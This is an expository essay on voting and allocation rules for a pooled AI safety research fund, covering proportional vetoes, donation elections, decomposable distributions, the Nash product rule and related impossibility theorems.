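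The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, uses a version of this rule to divide donations among charities. *Donation Election 2025* (2025) explains the rules for that year's vote, which ran from 24 November to 7 December. Eliminations stopped when three charities remained, and they split the money in proportion to their final votes. Anyone who had held an account since before 24 October could vote. Donating doesn't increase a person's voting power, according to the forum's *Donation Election Fund* page.

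The 2025 donation election had 314 voters and only 44 donors (*donation election 2025 winners*, 2025). The Animal Welfare Fund received $6,693.75, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,259.66 each. The previous year's election had 485 voters (*2024 Donation Election Results*, 2024).

The organisers allowed tactical voting and displayed a running count once they had 100 votes. A voter could see which charity was in fourth place and move it to the top of their ballot to help it into the final three. The organisers banned double voting and warned that they might cancel votes by groups mobilised to support their own organisation. They kept the exact closing time secret to discourage last-minute vote changes.

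Two or more options can tie for last place, and eliminating one may transfer enough votes to another to keep it in. The forum breaks these ties at random. A tie will seldom change much among hundreds of voters, but it can decide the result among three, as it does for A, B and C. If each has one vote, evaluations are eliminated first because nobody ranks them first, although two of the three parties prefer them to interpretability and two prefer them to verification. The other three programmes then tie with one vote each. Oversight wins if interpretability or verification is eliminated next. If oversight is eliminated, B's vote moves to verification, which wins the entire pool even though it is A's last choice. Under Mueller's rule, A could have vetoed it.

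The forum's practice of stopping at three avoids this tie. Interpretability, oversight and verification would each get a third of the money, giving payoffs of about 33 for A, 33 for B and 67 for C. If votes counted in proportion to contributions, the three programmes would get 60, 30 and 10 million, which is the default. Evaluations would get nothing either way. Instant-runoff voting tends to eliminate compromises that many people like but few rank first, and a funding pool may exist largely to pay for such compromises.

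### Removing the advantage of a good place in the order

Mueller's procedure draws the veto order at random, which is fair but leaves it to luck whether A or C ends up with nothing. If the parties could argue about the order, A would want to go last (C, B, A) if everyone were sincere, but first (A, B, C) if everyone looked ahead. Ianovski and Kondratev mention research by Bouveret and colleagues that looks for the order most likely to select the option with the best average rank, though that option can still be one member's worst.

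Under Ianovski and Kondratev's own remedy, *veto by consumption*, all members veto at the same time. Every option starts with the same amount of support, and each member reduces the support of its lowest-ranked remaining option at the same rate. When an option has no support left, it drops out, and the members who were vetoing it move on to their next-lowest remaining option. In the example, A starts on verification while B and C start on interpretability, which drops out first. B then joins A on verification, and C moves to evaluations. Once verification is out, B and C eliminate evaluations before A can eliminate oversight, so oversight wins and no draw is needed.

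Members still have a reason to misreport their rankings. If A pretends to rank oversight last, it wears oversight down from the start. Oversight then drops out after interpretability, and evaluations eventually beat verification, which raises A's payoff from 0 to 100.

A related rule starts each option with support equal to the number of members that rank it first. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that this rule, too, treats all voters alike and needs no arbitrary order. Under this rule, an option that a majority ranks first always wins. Starting every option with the same support can give a different result, as in an example from Ianovski and Kondratev. Sixty people rank three options a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. If starting support is based on first choices, a wins and the forty get their last choice. If every option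 starts with equal support, b wins and everyone gets their first or second choice. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe study a spectrum of veto rules that trade off majority rule against minority protection.

### Near-duplicates and collusion

A party can gain by putting nearly the same option on the list twice. Suppose A persuades the group to drop verification and to list two interpretability programmes that differ only in detail. B and C each have to use their only strike to remove one of them, which leaves A free to strike oversight. Evaluations now win in all six orders instead of one, and A's payoff is always 100.

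Mueller's limit of one proposal per member reduces this problem, since no member can submit the same idea twice. The group could also merge similar proposals before the vote, but it would need someone every member trusted to decide what counts as similar. Another remedy is to start each option with its first-choice support, so that splitting an option in two doesn't create more support for others to wear down. In this example, oversight then wins despite the duplicate. Veto by consumption doesn't help here, because it gives each duplicate a full unit of support.

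Members can also get around the limit by colluding. Suppose B proposes spending all 100 million on oversight, and C proposes 99 million for oversight and 1 million for verification. A can strike only one of the two. B and C strike the default and A's proposal, so one of the oversight plans wins regardless of the order in which members strike. A put in 60 million and gets nothing, while B and C control the outcome as fully as they could by majority vote.

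Members of a coalition have less power if they cannot write the list. If the list is the original four programmes and the parties strike in the order A, B, C, then A can strike oversight first, and B and C cannot bring it back. Ianovski and Kondratev cite results by Bezalel Peleg and Hervé Moulin showing that the sincere outcome corresponds to a *strong equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no group of members can all gain by changing their strategies together. This limits what a coalition can achieve with its strikes once the options are fixed. An outside panel could draw up the list, or members could submit sealed proposals.

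Sealed proposals work only if the members don't discuss them beforehand. Sauermann notes in *The effects of communication on the occurrence of the tyranny* that people can hardly form and maintain a coalition without opportunities to communicate. Research funders talk to each other constantly, and even without an agreement, B and C might make similar proposals because both like oversight. A charter could instead prohibit any proposal that leaves a member below its default payoff, but enforcing this would require honest information about what each member values. A might also ask for more than one strike, in proportion to the 60 million dollars it contributes.

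## Giving larger contributors more vetoes

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out how many options a group could safely strike if its veto power grew with its size. He counted voters, but his formula also works for money if we treat every dollar as a voter. If there are m options, a *coalition* (one or more members acting together) that holds a share s of the pool can strike ⌈m·s⌉ − 1 of them, which is the largest whole number below m·s. For example, when there are four options, a member with half the pool gets one strike, because m·s is 2 and the number of strikes must be less than that.

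A coalition *blocks* an option if its members all prefer every option in some set to it, and they have enough strikes to remove everything outside that set. They could then force a result they all like better. The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no coalition blocks. Every option in it is Pareto efficient among those listed, because all the funders together can strike all but one option and so would block any option they all like less than another.

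### The core for A, B and C

The table shows how many strikes each coalition has and how many it would need to block each programme if the winner received the whole 100 million. If there is no other programme that all of a coalition's members prefer to the one they want to block, the coalition would need four strikes, and no coalition has that many.

| Coalition | Share | Strikes it has | To block I | To block E | To block O | To block F |
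|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 90% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 70% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 40% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 100% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A can strike two programmes, so it blocks its two lowest-ranked, oversight and verification. B blocks interpretability with its only strike. No coalition has enough strikes to block evaluations, so they are the only programme in the core.

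If the three parties had equal shares, each would have one strike and the core would contain both evaluations and oversight. This is why Mueller's rule, which gives each party one veto, produced one or the other depending on the order. Weighting by money gives A a second strike, which removes oversight.

A and B each get a payoff of 100, up from 60 and 30 under the default. C gets nothing. If C stayed out, A and B would still choose evaluations with their 90 million, and C could spend its own 10 million on verification for a payoff of 10. C therefore has no reason to join.

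### Why some option always survives

Moulin showed that the core always contains at least one option, and a procedure called *veto tokens* helps to explain why. Each of the four programmes starts with five tokens, and each member gets one strike for every 5 million dollars it contributes. A then has 12 strikes, B has 6 and C has 2, so there are 20 strikes for 20 tokens. Members strike in an agreed order. Each strike removes one token from the member's lowest-ranked programme that still has any, and the last programme to run out of tokens wins. This follows a version in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* that allows members unequal numbers of strikes.

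Suppose A uses all its strikes first, then B, then C. A removes five tokens from verification, five from oversight and two from evaluations. B removes all five from interpretability and one from evaluations. C removes the last two from evaluations, which win because they run out of tokens last.

Suppose a coalition could block the winner of such a procedure. Its members would all prefer some set of options to the winner, and they would have more strikes than there are tokens outside that set. But the winner had tokens until the last strike, so no member ever struck an option they preferred to it. All their strikes must have landed outside the set, where there were too few tokens for that many strikes. This is a contradiction, so no coalition can block the winner, and the core is not empty.

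Giving the parties more vetoes would remove this guarantee. If C also had one strike, the three parties would have four strikes for four options. With their present rankings, evaluations would still remain, but if C ranked evaluations last, the parties would strike all four options.

Coalitions can cause the same problem. Suppose three equal members rank options a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab, respectively. Under Moulin's formula, any two members can strike one option. If they could strike two, the second and third members would block a, the first and third would block b, and the first and second would block c. Ianovski and Kondratev cite Moulin's general result that if veto power depends only on a coalition's size and the core is never empty, the core must include at least everything in the proportional veto core.

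### Picking one option from the core

The core often contains several options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. Veto tokens always select an option from the core, but the order of the strikes can determine which one. Peters (2023) explains in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* that an option is in the core exactly when some order of strikes would select it.

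*Veto by consumption* also picks from the core, and members don't need to take turns because they all strike at once. It chose oversight when members had equal weight. To weight members by their contributions, we start each programme with 25 units of support and let A remove 60 units an hour, B 30 and C 10.

| Minutes | A wears down | B and C wear down | Drops out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | Verification | Interpretability | Verification |
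| 25 to 37½ | Oversight | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 37½ to 50 | Oversight | Evaluations | Oversight |
| 50 to 60 | Evaluations | Evaluations | None (evaluations win) |

No party can gain by lying here. A can eliminate both verification and oversight by itself, and B and C eliminate interpretability before A can save it. But this result depends on the rankings and shares, since A could gain by lying when the three had equal power.

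### How the list of options sets veto power

C has a tenth of the pool, so it gets its first strike only when m/10 is greater than one, which requires at least 11 options. With ten options, A has five strikes, B has two and C has none. With 11, they have six, three and one. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide whether C has any veto of its own by choosing how many options to include.

Whether a longer list helps C depends on what the extra options are. Suppose someone divides interpretability into three projects, which makes six options. A now has three strikes and uses them on evaluations, oversight and verification. B and C together have only two strikes, so they can't remove all three interpretability projects, and one of those projects wins. In general, A can force this result whenever interpretability projects make up more than 40 per cent of the list. To do the same for its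 own favourite area, B would need that area to fill more than 70 per cent of the list, and C would need more than 90 per cent.

The generalised core in *Generalized Veto Core* offers a remedy, because it lets both voters and options have unequal weights. The voters' weights add up to one, and so do the options' weights. A coalition blocks an option if its members all prefer some set of options to it and the coalition's weight is greater than the combined weight of the options outside that set. At least one option is always left unblocked, whatever the weights are. If each research area has a weight of one quarter, the three interpretability projects get a twelfth each. A can then no longer block evaluations, which win again. Splitting an area into more projects no longer increases its weight, although someone still has to decide what counts as an area.

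C can also strike its least favourite option whenever that option weighs less than a tenth. The group could therefore let small members block unusual proposals by giving those proposals low weights. But the weights can also favour the largest member. If each programme's weight is the share of the money that comes from members who rank it first, interpretability gets 0.6, oversight 0.3, verification 0.1 and evaluations nothing. Interpretability then wins, as it would in a majority vote weighted by money.

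### Approving instead of ranking

Members may not want to rank dozens of proposals, and marking the ones they approve of is easier. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows why a group shouldn't simply turn those marks into rankings. Suppose three members contribute equally and are choosing among proposals a, b, c and d. The first approves of b and c, the second of b and d, and the third of c and d. If they fill in the rest of their rankings arbitrarily, they might get b, c, a, d; b, d, a, c; and c, d, a, b. Each member then strikes the proposal they ranked last, which removes d, c and b, so a wins although nobody approves of it.

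Halpern and colleagues propose a guarantee that depends on how many options people approve of. If voters holding more than a fraction 1 − s of the votes each approve of at least a fraction s of the options, then at least one of those voters should approve of the winner. The researchers prove that no rule can do better than this threshold for every possible set of ballots, and that one scoring rule achieves it for every value of s. Ordinary approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals, protects only groups with more than 1/(1 + s) of the votes.

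For members who approve of half the list, the best threshold is one half, while approval voting's threshold is two thirds. Suppose there are four options, and three members, each with 19 per cent of the money, approve of a and b, b and c, and a and c respectively. The remaining members, with 43 per cent, approve only of d. Under approval voting d wins by 43 to 38, although the three members who don't approve of it hold 57 per cent of the money. If each approval counted in proportion to how many options the member approved of, d would lose. Weighting approvals this way would also encourage members to approve of more than their own favourite.

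The guarantee does little for a small party on its own. C would have to approve of more than 90 per cent of the list to be sure of liking the winner. The guarantee also becomes harder to satisfy when a group chooses several options. Halpern and colleagues show that no rule can always give the best guarantee both to voters who want at least one approved option and to those who want two or more.

### Funding several programmes

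A research pool usually funds more than one programme. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends Moulin's core to choosing k options out of m. A coalition with share s then gets the largest whole number of strikes below (m − k + 1)·s. If it has enough strikes to bring in options that all its members prefer, it can insist that the group leave out some of the options they dislike.

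If A, B and C fund two of the four programmes, the multiplier is three instead of four. A has one strike and uses it on verification. B no longer has a strike of its own, but B and C have one together, and both rank interpretability last, so they strike it. This leaves evaluations and oversight, the only pair in the core. The same pair improves on the default if evaluations get 60 million and oversight 40 million.

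Aziz and colleagues prove that a selection of this kind always exists. A group can find one by choosing an option from the ordinary core, removing it from the list and repeating the procedure with the rest. Here the group would choose evaluations first and then oversight. Running veto by consumption once and keeping the last two options doesn't always work, because that pair may lie outside the core.

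The multiwinner core doesn't determine how to divide the money between the chosen programmes. If evaluations and oversight got 50 million each, A's payoff would be 50, which is below its default. Aziz and colleagues also assume that the group picks a fixed number of options, whereas research programmes vary in cost.

The rule also doesn't promise members a programme they like; it only protects them from having too many they dislike. Aziz and colleagues give funding cuts as an example of where this kind of protection makes sense. It could also suit a safety pool whose members fear that certain experiments are dangerous. But a group can't simply add an equally strong right to include favourites, because one coalition may insist on a programme that another insists on excluding. Checking whether a selection is in the core can also be very slow for large groups, although a small pool could do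 it quickly.

### Too many options to list

The parties could vote on distributions of the money instead of on programmes, which would also settle how much each programme gets. But even in steps of 1 million dollars, 100 million can be divided among four programmes in 176,851 ways. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues study how to choose from enormous or infinite lists in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They draw a random sample of options from an agreed source, then repeatedly pick a random voter to strike the remaining option that voter likes least, until one is left. A pool could make each party's chance of being picked proportional to its contribution.

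The winner will probably be in an approximate core, in which every coalition counts as if its share were smaller by an allowance ε. This core is never empty if ε is above zero. If ε is zero, it can be empty, for example when the options are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and everyone always prefers a larger number. The sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it grows roughly with 1/ε², and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

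The formula in their proof requires about 10,800 sampled options if the allowance ε is 0.1 and the group wants 95 per cent certainty. That would be too many for research directors to read, and an allowance of 0.1 would cancel C's entire share. Much smaller samples worked well in a simulation in which a language model played 100 voters with opinions on 100 political statements. When veto by consumption used only 20 voters and 20 statements, its winner needed an average allowance of at most 0.0014 on each of six topics. Winners under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, needed between about 0.013 and 0.087. It is unknown whether real funders choosing research budgets would produce similar results.

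The source of the sample matters for the same reason as the list. If most of the sampled budgets give nearly all the money to interpretability, A can veto the rest. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the voters must find the source broadly acceptable, so the members would have to agree on one before using the rule.

### Vetoes by money or by member

The main argument for tying vetoes to contributions is that it makes A more willing to join. With equal vetoes, A's average payoff was far below its default, but with vetoes in proportion to contributions it is 100. Proportional vetoes also remove a way to cheat. Under Mueller's rule, A could sign up three subsidiaries as separate members and get three vetoes. Under Moulin's rule, the three subsidiaries together would have the same power as A alone.

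Strikes come in whole numbers, so a party can sometimes contribute less without losing a strike, which weakens its incentive to contribute. A could cut its contribution from 60 to 41 million and still have more than half the pool, which is enough for two strikes out of four options. It could then spend the other 19 million on interpretability on its own. A longer list of options would reduce this problem because each strike would require a smaller share of the pool.

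The case for equal vetoes is stronger when money is a poor measure of what a member brings or has at stake, as with a foundation that represents outsiders or a company that has a leading model. Moulin's rule gives a small contributor almost no protection unless the list of options is long or the contributor finds allies.

In the example, the outcome depends on A's share of the total veto weight. At half or below, oversight returns to the core, and A may end up with nothing it approves of. Between half and three quarters, evaluations win. Above three quarters, A can impose interpretability. When only one programme can win, money-based vetoes seem better for this pool, because they put C's 10 million at risk, while equal vetoes put A's 60 million at risk. This would change if the others needed C for something besides its money.

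The studies of these rules contain no example of an AI safety fund that uses either kind of veto. The closest established practice is how two equal parties select arbitrators. The core for two such parties consists of the Pareto efficient candidates in the top half of both parties' rankings, and Ianovski and Kondratev note that nearly every procedure for selecting arbitrators picks someone from it.

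## Letting each contribution follow its owner's preferences

With vetoes proportional to contributions, the whole pool went to evaluations, so C's 10 million dollars paid for a programme that C doesn't approve of. This happened partly because only one programme could win. If the parties divide the pool among several programmes, they can try to spend each contribution on something its owner wants.

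A distribution is *decomposable* if we can divide it into one part per member, each equal to that member's contribution and spent only on programmes the member approves of. Suppose A, B and C put 60 million into evaluations and 40 million into oversight. A's money covers the evaluations, and B's and C's money covers the oversight, so this distribution is decomposable. An even split would not be decomposable, because A approves of evaluations but not oversight, and at least 10 million of its money would have to go to oversight.

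We can test this without finding the breakdown. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) states that a distribution is decomposable exactly when, for every group of members, the programmes that at least one of them approves of receive at least as much in total as the group contributes. For example, B and C contribute 40 million together, so evaluations, oversight and verification must get at least 40 million between them.

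A city council dividing up tax revenue could ignore this test because taxpayers had no choice about paying, but a company or foundation could have kept its money. *Funding Public Projects* points out that some donor groups never collect the money and only recommend where each donor should send its own. A donor is likely to ignore a recommendation to fund something it rejects. Greger (2024), in *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination*, warns that parties who lose out may end an agreement, leaving even the parties it favoured worse off in the long run.

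### Three ways to divide the pool

The *utilitarian rule* maximises the members' total payoff. If we weight each member's payoff by its contribution, a programme's score is the total contributed by the members who approve of it. Interpretability scores 60, evaluations 90, oversight 40 and verification 10. Each dollar adds the most to the total payoff when it goes to evaluations, so they get the whole pool, again including the money from C, which rejects them.

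The group could instead give each member sole control of its own contribution. Italy similarly lets taxpayers direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to a non-profit organisation. In 2017, more than 10 million people took part, directing over 300 million euros. *Funding Public Projects* argues that the scheme may miss distributions that everyone would prefer, because each taxpayer names just one organisation. If two people have different favourites but share a second choice, their selections don't show it. A and B have the same problem with evaluations, and sole control returns them to the default.

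The *conditional utilitarian rule* combines the two ideas. Each member's money goes to the programme with the most support among those the member approves, with an equal split if there is a tie. A's 60 million goes to evaluations, because they have more support than interpretability. B's 30 million also goes to evaluations, and C's 10 million goes to oversight.

| Rule | Distribution | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Decomposable? |
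|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, weighted by contribution | E 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Sole control | I 60, O 30, F 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | E 90, O 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | Yes |

C's payoff under the conditional utilitarian rule is 10, which is 30 less than under the default, because B has moved its money from oversight to evaluations. C would therefore prefer that the others had never formed a pool. But joining the pool doesn't make C worse off, because its payoff would also be 10 if the others pooled their money without it.

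How well A and C do depends on where B's money goes. Every split from 60 million for evaluations and 40 million for oversight to 90 million and 10 million is decomposable and efficient. The conditional utilitarian rule selects the 90–10 split, which A likes best, because A has more money than C. If support were measured by the number of members instead of their money, evaluations and oversight would tie with two each. B would then split its money equally, giving payoffs of 75 for A, 100 for B and 25 for C. But A could move all of B's money to evaluations by signing up a subsidiary as another member.

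### Honest reports and wasted money

The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof if members care only about how much money their approved programmes receive. An honest member's own contribution goes to something it approves of, so the member could gain by lying only by redirecting other members' money. If it hides its approval of a programme, that programme loses support, and the rule may send other members' money elsewhere. If it claims to approve of a programme it dislikes, it may draw money away from programmes it likes. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017), which credits the rule to the economist Conal Duddy, proves that neither kind of lie helps, even when programmes tie.

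The proof assumes that a member values its approved programmes equally, but B ranks oversight above evaluations. If B hides its approval of evaluations, evaluations tie with interpretability at 60, so A splits its money between those two. B's and C's money goes to oversight, which gets 40 million instead of 10 million, while evaluations fall from 90 million to 30 million. B benefits from the lie if it values a dollar for evaluations less than half as much as a dollar for oversight. A pool using this rule should therefore ask members to approve only programmes they value about equally.

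The rule can also waste money in larger groups. Brandl and colleagues use an example in which five funders contribute equally to four projects, here called P, Q, R and S. Suppose each funder gives 10 million. Funders 1, 2 and 5 put their money into P, which has three supporters. Funder 3 approves of Q and R, which have two supporters each, so it gives 5 million to each. Funder 4 does the same with Q and S. P receives 30 million, Q receives 10 million, and R and S receive 5 million each.

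| Funder | Approves of | Payoff under the rule | Payoff with P 35, Q 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and R | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | P and S | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | Q and R | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | Q and S | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | P | 30 | 35 |

Moving the money from R and S to P and Q would raise funder 5's payoff by 5 million without lowering anyone else's. But P's supporters contributed only 30 million, so the last 5 million for P would have to come from funders 3 and 4, who don't approve of it. Any Pareto improvement on the conditional utilitarian rule's result would likewise spend some member's money on something it rejects, because the rule already achieves the highest total payoff of any decomposable distribution.

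In one example from *Fair mixing*, the waste grows with the number of members. With 1,000 members, a different distribution would give every one of them at least 3.5 times as much. However, the rule is always efficient with at most four members or at most three programmes. Aziz and colleagues also found consistently low losses in simulations of relatively small groups.

### An impossibility theorem

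The utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof but can leave a member with nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule is also strategyproof and gives every member something, but it can be inefficient. In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) proved that no rule that treats all members and all options alike can be both efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing each of n members a payoff of at least 1/n of the total.

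According to Brandl and colleagues, that proof needed at least five members and 17 options. Bogomolnaia and her co-authors conjectured that even guaranteeing each member an arbitrarily small amount was impossible, and they couldn't determine whether the equal-treatment conditions were necessary. Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, studied a guarantee that gives larger groups a better chance that at least one of their members likes the outcome. He showed that this guarantee is compatible with equal treatment, efficiency and strategyproofness only if there are at most four members or at most three options.

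If we keep equal treatment, the five-funder example gives a short proof of the conjecture, which Brandl and colleagues set out. Suppose a rule has all the desired properties, and change the example so that funder 4 really approves of P and Q:

1. Swapping the names of Q and R would now leave the same collection of ballots, so the rule must give them equal amounts.
2. Funder 3 approves only of Q and R and must get something, so both receive money. Funder 4 doesn't approve of R, so its payoff is less than the full 50 million.
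3. Funder 4 now lies and says it approves of Q and S, which produces the ballots in the table. R and S are interchangeable there, so they get equal amounts.
4. If those amounts were above zero, moving the money to P and Q would help funder 5 and hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore gives R and S nothing.
5. All 50 million goes to P and Q, and funder 4 really approves of both. It has gained by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

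*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker, 2021) removed the equal-treatment conditions. It reported that, with at least six members and four programmes, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing every member that at least one programme they approve will receive money.

The researchers used a computer to find the proof. A computer can't try every rule, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a pool. The researchers therefore used the fact that which programmes get money is enough to determine whether a distribution is efficient and whether it gives every member something. They also considered only extreme lies, such as one that raises a member's payoff from part of the pool to all of it. This left a finite problem of choosing which programmes should get money for each set of ballots. They used a SAT solver, a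 program that determines whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, and it found that no set of choices met all the conditions.

The resulting proof covers 386 sets of ballots. It begins with six members whose ballots leave only three possible sets of funded programmes. It then changes one member's ballot at a time, ruling out possibilities at each step, until it returns to the original ballots and contradicts whatever it assumed about them. The proof doesn't use the amounts contributed, so the theorem also applies when members contribute unequal amounts. It doesn't apply to A, B and C, because the conditional utilitarian rule satisfies all three conditions when there are only three members.

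### Which condition to give up

A larger pool has to give up something. The guarantee that every member gets something seems the worst thing for a voluntary group to give up, since a party has little reason to contribute if all the money may go to programmes it rejects.

Giving up strategyproofness is more reasonable. *Funding Public Projects* puts efficiency first, accepts that members may lie, and recommends the Nash product rule, which maximises the product of the members' payoffs. Brandl and colleagues describe another efficient and decomposable rule, the *sequential utilitarian rule*. It first gives the most popular programme the money of every member who approves of it. It then increases the weight of the remaining members' votes until another programme is equally popular, gives that programme the money of those who approve of it, and repeats this until all the money is assigned. In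 the five-funder example, funders 1, 2 and 5 pay for P, and then funders 3 and 4 pay for Q, so no money goes to R or S. Under this rule, a programme never loses money when one more member approves of it, though members can still gain from other lies.

Members can also safely give up strategyproofness if the pool can keep them from using results they claimed not to want. Suppose there are three equal contributors: the first approves of P and Q, the second of only Q, and the third of only R. The *egalitarian rule* makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Here it splits the money equally between Q and R. If the first contributor claims to like only P, the rule funds all three projects equally, and that contributor's payoff rises from half the pool to two thirds. If the pool then shuts it out of Q's results, its payoff is only one third. Aziz and colleagues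 prove in *Fair mixing* that the threat of exclusion always removes the incentive to lie under this rule. But exclusion is impossible for published research, and the rule ignores how much each member paid. In the worked example, the rule would split the pool evenly between evaluations and oversight and leave A with 50, less than its default of 60.

For a pool of perhaps five to ten members, the conditional utilitarian rule seems best. It gives up some efficiency, but the losses are likely to be small, and members with secret research agendas have no reason to misreport which programmes they approve of. If members' preferences are public, lying is harder, and a more efficient rule becomes more attractive.

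The conflict also depends on treating programmes as substitutes, so that a dollar for one approved programme is as good as a dollar for another. Some research programmes are complements, as when an evaluation is useful only alongside a method for fixing what it finds. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies members who need certain programmes in fixed proportions, so that the programme furthest behind limits their payoff. With such preferences, there is a rule under which no member or group can gain by lying or contributing less. Greger shows that this rule is also efficient and fair, and that it distributes the money as it would be distributed if each member spent its own share in its own interest.

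Suppose the payoff to each of A, B and C is the smaller of the amounts spent on its two approved programmes. A divides its money equally between interpretability and evaluations, B puts all of its money into oversight, and C puts all of its money into verification. Interpretability, evaluations and oversight get 30 million each, and verification gets 10 million. No party can do better by moving its own money, and no other distribution would help one party without hurting another. With these preferences, the parties don't need a pool to divide their money efficiently, although they might still contribute too little in total.

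### Programmes with a minimum cost

The rules so far assume that money can be divided freely among projects, but a research programme may need a laboratory or a computing cluster that is useless if only half built. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (Aziz and Ganguly, 2021) studies groups in which each project has a fixed cost and each member sets a maximum budget. The group funds a project completely or not at all, and members keep whatever the group doesn't spend. A member's payoff is the total cost of the funded projects it approves of.

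An outcome is *implementable* if every member pays only for projects it approves of. This condition is the fixed-cost version of decomposability. An outcome is *individually rational* if every member does at least as well as it could by spending its budget alone. Aziz and Ganguly prove that there is always an outcome that meets both conditions and cannot be improved on by any other implementable outcome.

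Suppose interpretability costs 50 million, evaluations 80 million, oversight 40 million and verification 50 million. Verification can't be funded, because C is its only supporter and has 10 million. A and B can pay for evaluations together, which gives payoffs of 80, 80 and 0 for A, B and C. Alternatively, A can pay for interpretability while B and C pay for oversight, which gives payoffs of 50, 40 and 40. Both outcomes meet the conditions, but only funding evaluations is stable. If the parties chose interpretability and oversight, A and B could both do better by withdrawing their money and funding evaluations together.

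C gets nothing under the stable outcome, though it also pays nothing. When projects have fixed costs, no rule can guarantee every member an approved project, but a rule can guarantee that members it doesn't help get their money back. The usual rules don't guarantee even this. Aziz and Ganguly note that maximising the total payoff, the lowest payoffs or the product of payoffs can each leave a member paying more than it gets back in approved projects.

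Requiring parties to pay only for what they approve of can also block valuable projects. Suppose evaluations cost 95 million instead of 80 million. A and B together have only 90 million, so they can't fund evaluations without C. The utilitarian rule, if it simply adds up the three payoffs, would fund evaluations and charge C at least 5 million for something it rejects. Under an implementable rule, the parties could fund only interpretability and oversight unless A or B found another 5 million.

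Finding the best set of projects can be very slow when there are many of them. Aziz and Ganguly show that the problem is computationally hard even for a single funder, because it includes the classic puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up as closely as possible to a target without exceeding it. A small pool can check every combination, since twenty proposals form about a million sets and there is a fast method for testing whether members can pay for a given set using only money from its supporters.

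Lowering a programme's minimum cost may help the members more than a better rule would. If the evaluations team could do useful work with 60 million, A could pay for it alone, while B and C paid for oversight. The payoffs would be 60, 100 and 40, and all three parties would fund only research they approve of.

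## The Nash product rule

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, C gets a payoff of 10 in the pool, which is no more than it would get by staying out. The rule can also waste money in larger groups. The *Nash product rule* improves on both points, but it gives up strategyproofness. It chooses the distribution that maximises the product of the members' payoffs, after raising each payoff to the power of its owner's contribution. For A, B and C, it maximises

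(A's payoff)⁶⁰ × (B's payoff)³⁰ × (C's payoff)¹⁰.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which distribution is best, so the pool can instead maximise 60 log(A's payoff) + 30 log(B's payoff) + 10 log(C's payoff).

### Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them

The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of payoffs, leaves C with nothing. The Nash rule never does this, because the product of the payoffs would then be zero. More generally, the product responds to percentage changes in payoffs. An extra million dollars for oversight doubles C's payoff if C has only 1 million, but adds only about 1 per cent if C already has 99 million. The Nash rule therefore gives heavy weight to the first few million for a neglected member, even if that member contributed little.

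In the worked example, interpretability gets nothing. Only A approves of it, and moving its money to evaluations would leave A's payoff unchanged and raise B's. Verification gets nothing either, because moving its money to oversight would help B without hurting C. If evaluations get x million, oversight gets 100 − x, and the payoffs are x for A, 100 for B and 100 − x for C. B's payoff doesn't depend on x, so the rule maximises

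60 log x + 10 log(100 − x).

The maximum is where 60/x = 10/(100 − x), which gives x = 600/7. Evaluations get about 85.7 million and oversight gets about 14.3 million. The payoffs are 85.7 for A, 100 for B and 14.3 for C.

Without the powers, the rule would split the pool evenly between the two programmes, and A's payoff would be 50 even though it paid in 60. *Funding Public Projects* rejects this version because members with tiny contributions would have as much influence as those with large ones. The powers also remove any reason to sign up subsidiaries as separate members, since three subsidiaries contributing 20 million each would affect the product exactly as A does.

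### Who pays for what

The rule is efficient because any change that raises one member's payoff without lowering another's also raises the product. In the earlier example with five funders, it gives 30 million to P and 20 million to Q, and wastes nothing on R and S.

The Nash product rule is also decomposable, so each member pays only for programmes it approves of. Florian Brandl and his co-authors prove this in *Funding Public Projects* by calculating how much an extra dollar for each programme would add to the weighted sum of logarithms. Each supporter of a programme adds its contribution divided by its payoff, which is 60/85.7 = 0.7 for A, 30/100 = 0.3 for B and 10/14.3 = 0.7 for C.

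| Programme | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.7 | | | 0.7 |
| Evaluations | 0.7 | 0.3 | | 1 |
| Oversight | | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Verification | | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

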